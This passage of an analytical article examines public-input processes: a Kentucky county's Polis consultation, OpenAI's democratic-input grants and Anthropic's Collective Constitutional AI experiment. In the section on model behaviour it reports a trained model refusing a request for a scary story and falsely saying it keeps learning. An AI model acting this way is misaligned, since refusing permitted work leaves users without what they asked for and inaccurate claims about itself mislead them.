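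Newer models have largely removed the limit on input length that constrained the 2023 experiments. At 140 characters each, 3,940 statements would total about 550,000 characters, or roughly 140,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). Claude could accept about 100,000 tokens when the paper appeared. Some Gemini models have accepted a million since 2024, enough to process every statement in a conversation of this size at once.

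The public report warns readers to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions, because the model may have invented something. The way Sensemaker sorts ideas into topics can also affect how readers understand the results. It placed 21 ideas about homelessness under housing, and another 59 about homelessness and social services under public safety. An official who read only the housing section would see much less concern about homelessness than residents had expressed.

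The consultation attracted national attention. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project* reports that Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute have since started a similar national project called "We the People".

### How much residents agreed

Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* said that residents "agree on almost everything". The strongest evidence for this is Apolitical's report that more than half of the ideas reached at least 80% agreement.

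This figure comes from people who chose to take part. To reach beyond the usual audience, volunteers visited soup kitchens, rural diners, flea markets and the queue at the vehicle licensing office, and the county took library iPads to areas with less internet access. But the website stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how well this worked or adjust the results for underrepresented groups. Even during the voting it was difficult to tell who was taking part, according to the Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*.

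The reliability of each percentage also depends on the number of votes behind it. The average idea received about 263 votes. If the voters were a random sample, 80% agreement on that many votes would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. An idea that arrived in the last days may have had far fewer votes. If only ten people voted on it and eight agreed, true support could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, even in a random sample. Passes can also distort the figure. When 40 people agree, 10 disagree and 50 pass, agreement is 80% if passes are excluded and 40% if they are included.

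High agreement is also normal in Polis, as Gelauff's data showed. This makes it hard to conclude that Bowling Green is unusually united, even though the 80% threshold is stricter than a simple majority. The headline figure also counts ideas instead of issues, so a popular subject is counted many times. Roads and traffic alone accounted for 209 ideas.

The biggest problem is that many of the ideas left out who would pay or what residents would have to give up. Residents agreed on many goals but disagreed more when an idea included those details. They overwhelmingly wanted more sidewalks, and they liked bike lanes, but support for bike projects was more mixed when they required large tax increases or took space from cars. Residents broadly agreed that the county needs more affordable housing, but agreed much less on rent regulation, mandates or using taxes to pay for it. They were also divided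 on fluoride in the water, nuclear energy and some surveillance tools.

To account for this, planners have since devised an index for the county's next comprehensive plan that measures how evenly support is spread across opinion groups. It separates ideas that all the groups like from those they all dislike and those that split them. This is more useful to a planner than a list of everything above 80%, because it also identifies the proposals that need more discussion.

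### What the county did with the results

In April 2025, soon after voting closed, MIT Technology Review (2025) wrote that the real test was whether the government would act on the results. As a first step, volunteers in eight groups, covering subjects such as housing, tourism and public health, reviewed the public's ideas alongside their own and made recommendations. Innovation Engine combined these into a plan with nine priorities, which went to the county's governing body, the Fiscal Court, on 30 April 2026. This was more than thirteen months after the vote, so the time Sensemaker saved was a small part of the whole process.

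The plan reflects the votes more clearly in some places than in others. It calls for a developed riverfront, more varied housing, farmland protection and startup accelerators, all of which residents supported. But its first priority is a shared story and brand for the region, and its second is to attract new kinds of talent. Residents had asked for relief from congestion on Scottsville Road and were enthusiastic about passenger rail to Nashville. The infrastructure chapter mentions neither, though it proposes shuttles for shift workers and better-connected greenways.

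The volunteers may have had good reasons for these choices, since a popular idea can be too expensive or outside the county's powers. But the plan's summaries of its nine priorities do not cite vote results, so a resident can't easily tell which priorities came from the public and which from the volunteers. The point-by-point replies on Taiwan's Join platform avoid this problem.

The riverfront is the clearest case of officials using a result. Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News in *What Could BG Be?* that more than 80% of the feedback on its redevelopment was positive. The county had already held many planning sessions about the area, so the vote strengthened an existing project. The consultation contributed more to the amphitheatre that the county is now considering there, since County News attributes the idea to residents' feedback.

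The largest effect may still come through a new comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes the April document as the basis for that plan. Planners are preparing it for the 2027 planning cycle and will have to settle questions of cost and land use that most of the popular ideas left open.

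## OpenAI's grants and Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic experimented with asking the public how their models should behave, though both kept the final decision for themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paid ten teams to design ways of asking the public and took advice from Megill. Anthropic trained a model on principles that about a thousand Americans had voted on in Polis.

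### Megill's argument

Megill's case starts with his belief that democracy has barely changed in hundreds of years. He thinks voters still have to squeeze many different beliefs into one vote every few years, and that as a result governments often fail to reflect what people want and politics tends towards polarisation. This paraphrase of his view comes from TIME's *Inside OpenAI’s Plan to Make AI More ‘Democratic’* (2024), by the journalist Billy Perrigo.

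Arithmetic supports the complaint. A ballot with two candidates records one of two choices. Someone who votes agree, disagree or pass on 38 statements, the average in Anthropic's experiment, can answer in 3³⁸ ways, more than a billion billion. Most of those combinations would never occur, because people's opinions are related, but Polis still collects far more information about each person than an election does.

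However, unlike an election, a Polis conversation can't remove anyone from power. Megill shows that better information about public opinion is available, but not why a company would act on it when doing so is expensive.

Other people made different arguments for public input. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Perrigo in November 2023 that "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". People would talk to a language model instead of evaluating each other's ideas, as they do in Polis. The Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit led by Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, explained in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it wanted the public to influence models because AI will affect how people work and communicate. Huang also wanted lighter and faster processes for the many small decisions AI companies make, according to cchange.xyz's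 *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*.

The most ambitious version is in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023). The paper argues that choosing the goal of the most powerful systems amounts to choosing the future. If humanity should choose its own future, those systems should follow the "will of humanity", defined as everyone's considered preferences across all possible futures. But the paper takes no firm position on the hardest part, which is how to combine billions of conflicting preferences into one decision. Megill joined the discussions behind the paper, though it says that taking part did not imply endorsement.

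### OpenAI's grants

In early May 2023 Megill met seven OpenAI employees at the company's San Francisco headquarters, including the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who wanted his help. Later that month OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. It named Polis among the approaches that had inspired the programme and listed Megill in its acknowledgements. Perrigo reported that Megill advised the company on using deliberative technology. Huang has said that the Collective Intelligence Project also helped to shape the call for proposals.

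The suggested questions included whether assistants should give medical or legal advice and how they should discuss public figures. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. Each winning team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its findings by 20 October, about three months after OpenAI chose the winners. OpenAI said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

One of the winners, Recursive Public, used Polis and brought vTaiwan volunteers together with researchers from Britain. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023) records the team presenting early results at a demo day that Megill attended. International participants largely agreed that a mix of stakeholders should help to regulate AI globally, but disagreed about the pursuit of superintelligence and how much to focus on existential risk. In Taiwan, people were split over a comedian using ChatGPT to write jokes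 about LGBTQ groups. The team then held a face-to-face meeting there, where people could discuss their reasons.

Another team, Collective Dialogues, used language models to help turn public discussions into written policies. This took two weeks, compared with perhaps six months for a similar process in peacekeeping. At the demo day the team said its policy had broad support, but that it might have picked an easy issue. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) later reported that all the guidelines the team produced with US participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. This is better evidence of agreement across parties than Polis usually provides, because the team measured support by party. Even so, a few people in every session thought it was wrong to stop assistants from answering certain questions,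 whatever the reason.

A third team, Generative Social Choice, worked on how to represent such minorities. If a list of five statements has to represent 1,000 people, each statement stands for 200 of them. Whenever 200 people could all approve of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the list. Mathematicians call this condition justified representation. Older methods test it only against statements that people have already submitted, but this team used a language model to search for new ones and predict who would approve of them, so the guarantee depends on how well the model does both tasks. Polis's consensus score favors statements that every group accepts, while this method can also represent a view that only a fifth of people hold.

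### What OpenAI did next

In January 2024 OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. Teddy Lee, a member of the team, explained the company's motives in a talk that April, published as OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). He argued that no small group can be trusted to make the best choices for the rest of humanity. He also gave commercial reasons, saying that models suited to local markets attract more paying customers and models that behave as the public wants are less likely to provoke severe regulation.

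The following month OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the draft as a complement to the collective alignment work. After pilot studies, OpenAI ran a larger exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a set of prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

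OpenAI turned these differences into proposed changes. After an internal review that also considered safety risks and product plans, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Participants had less control over the agenda than they would have had in Polis, because OpenAI chose the prompts and they could not vote on each other's ideas. By ranking actual responses, though, they could see what a rule would mean in practice.

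As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism that the company was investing in. More than three years after the first call, public input had led to some changes in the rules for OpenAI's models, but it remained advisory.

### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic already trained its model Claude on a constitution, a list of principles its employees had written, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing a model's values. It therefore worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to see what the public would write. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) give the full account in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Megill is not one of the paper's seven authors,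 but they thank him and Small for support and guidance. Anthropic chose Polis partly because it had already worked with the Polis team on the 2023 study of language models.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region but not by race. They saw a modified version of Polis that asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and required them to vote on 30 statements before writing their own. Together they cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

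Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus. They took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723, which slightly fewer than half of the statements met. With two groups, a statement could reach that score if about 85% of each group agreed with it, since 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

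The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own.

To train a model on the public constitution, the team used Constitutional AI. For each prompt in a large collection, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices train a second model to score responses, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. The team trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

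### How the researchers' choices shaped the text

The recruits did not represent all US adults. To take part, people had to say they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this requirement because people in their pilots had submitted nonsense. They argue that it was unlikely to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but the requirement was much stricter than having heard of ChatGPT.

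The 21 seed statements also mattered more than the researchers suggest, because they could become part of the constitution themselves. Nine appear in the final text, some merged with similar statements from participants, and five of those nine were inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seed statements probably made little difference, because only the first voters were especially likely to see them.

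This makes the overlap between the two documents harder to interpret. The researchers found that about half of the concepts in the two constitutions matched. One match Anthropic highlighted was a principle about respecting "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". Its wording is almost identical to that of a seed statement the organisers had based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants endorsed the principle but did not come up with it independently.

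The public constitution puts more emphasis than Anthropic's own on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria agreed in advance. It rejected about three quarters of the submissions, a much larger share than in the conversations that Gelauff studied. Many were duplicates or made no sense, but it rejected some based on a judgement about what a model could do. For example, it rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. Models can now send email and operate other software, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a practical question.

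Merging the duplicates was a political choice as well as a technical one. If fifty people independently propose honesty, keeping all fifty statements would make honesty count for more in training, while merging them gives it the same weight as an idea one person proposed. The team debated this, and Anthropic admitted it was not sure it had chosen correctly. The cutoff was also arbitrary, since a longer Anthropic constitution would have let in more public statements.

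### What changed in the model

The public constitution did not make the model noticeably less capable or less helpful. For the last two rows of the table, people chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The researchers converted those choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
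| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harm rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The paper labels the harm rating "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so the rating is difficult to interpret. Either way, the difference is small, because a gap of 22 Elo points means people would choose the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

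The clearest improvement was on a test of social bias, where the public model did better in all nine categories, including age, race and disability. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the new principle about accessibility. This shows that a constitution's content can matter, but not that it has to come from the public, since Anthropic's staff could have written the same principle. Asking a thousand people helped because they noticed something the staff had left out.

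Anthropic later used at least one of their ideas in Claude 3. It reported in the model card, published in March 2024, that it had added a principle on disability rights from this research.

On questions from US opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the whole political spectrum, which seems to contradict the purpose of the experiment. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, it may have been doing what participants wanted, since they had asked for impartiality rather than a chatbot that shared their politics.

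Nobody measured directly whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) points out that this was still an open question for models trained this way. Huang and colleagues instead offer example conversations, some of which show how a popular principle can go wrong. The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused a user's request for a very scary story. Another principle favours signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model said it was continuously learning and getting smarter, while the other model correctly said that it did not learn from its conversations. The researchers present the public model's answer as a sign that it followed its principles, but the answer also broke the principles on truthfulness.

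### Agreement and vague principles

Participants agreed that AI should not be scary, probably without thinking of ghost stories. As in Taiwan and Bowling Green, statements that left out the difficult cases won wide support. Under the public constitution, a model should choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable", but these criteria give it almost no guidance. The model should also choose the most creative response and the one that sticks most closely to facts, but the constitution does not rank these two criteria.

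The same filter affected the seed statements. The researchers had marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, on subjects such as free speech, historical injustice and support for democracy, but only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final text. Huang and colleagues take the high level of agreement as a sign that public participation could overcome partisan divides. But they did not compare the votes of Democrats and Republicans, and the scoring method left out the statements on which the two opinion groups disagreed most.

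*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post by the Odyssean Institute, blames the organisers for not giving participants enough information about language models. That is fair for a statement such as "AI should be more convenient". The post also criticises the request that a model admit when it doesn't know something, which is less fair because the request is sensible.

Concrete examples may help more than background information. In the April 2024 talk, Kevin Feng, whose team also received an OpenAI grant, gave the example of a rule that a model should consider "both sides" of political issues, which becomes unclear when a Canadian asks the model to compare four parties. His team therefore collected sample questions, starting with 33 about legal advice, and asked 20 legal experts what a good response would depend on. This method reveals disagreements before a company writes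 the rule, but it takes more of each participant's time than voting on statements.

### Does public input make a model legitimate?

Huang and colleagues base their case for legitimacy on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's idea of fair procedure. People disagree about morality, so nobody can simply program the correct theory into a machine, but they may accept principles produced by a process that gives no side an arbitrary advantage. The voting came close to this standard, because all participants could propose statements and vote on equal terms. The stages before and after the voting did not, because the organisers chose the participants, the question, the cutoff and the final wording, and Anthropic decided what, if anything, would reach Claude.

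*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The warning is only partly right. The consensus score gave the smaller opinion group a veto, but it did not protect minorities that Polis failed to detect.

People outside the United States had no vote, although Claude is used in many countries. Anthropic's constitution has four principles against offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The public constitution has no equivalent, and a seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives did not make it into the final text. A national vote can therefore remove protections for people who could not take part. The researchers say that the sample does not speak for other countries. OpenAI's 2025 exercise covered more countries, but about a third of the participants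 lived in the United States and all participants had to read English.

The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a more basic objection in *There's a model for democratizing AI*. He argues that OpenAI's grants offered democracy without politics, because the results would not bind the company, the process was meant to reach consensus, and the questions were ones OpenAI would rather not answer itself. For Farrell, democracy is also a way for groups with conflicting interests to gain enough power to limit each other. His example is the Hollywood actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which went on strike in 2023 and won terms on how studios could use AI versions of its members.

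The programme's details support much of this. The grants covered only model behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that they left out matters such as economic impact and who benefits from AI. But a union bargains for its members, and most people affected by chatbots don't have one. Polis could help them find out what they agree on, although it would not give them anything like the power to strike.

Megill does not appear to have replied to Farrell publicly. The organisers accepted parts of the objection, either in advance or later. In its call, OpenAI described the grants as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute, and warned applicants about "participation washing", in which consultation makes a decision look more democratic than it is. Huang and colleagues write that their method does not cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by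 distracting from them. The experiments' claims are reasonably limited, but Farrell's main point remains unanswered because the company still decides whether to listen.

A company could partly answer it without giving up all control. It could say before a vote how much support would lead it to adopt a principle, and publicly explain each refusal. OpenAI gave some reasons for rejecting proposals in 2025, but only after it had seen the results. Anthropic told participants it would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", but it used them to train a research model, while Claude continued to rely on the constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated.
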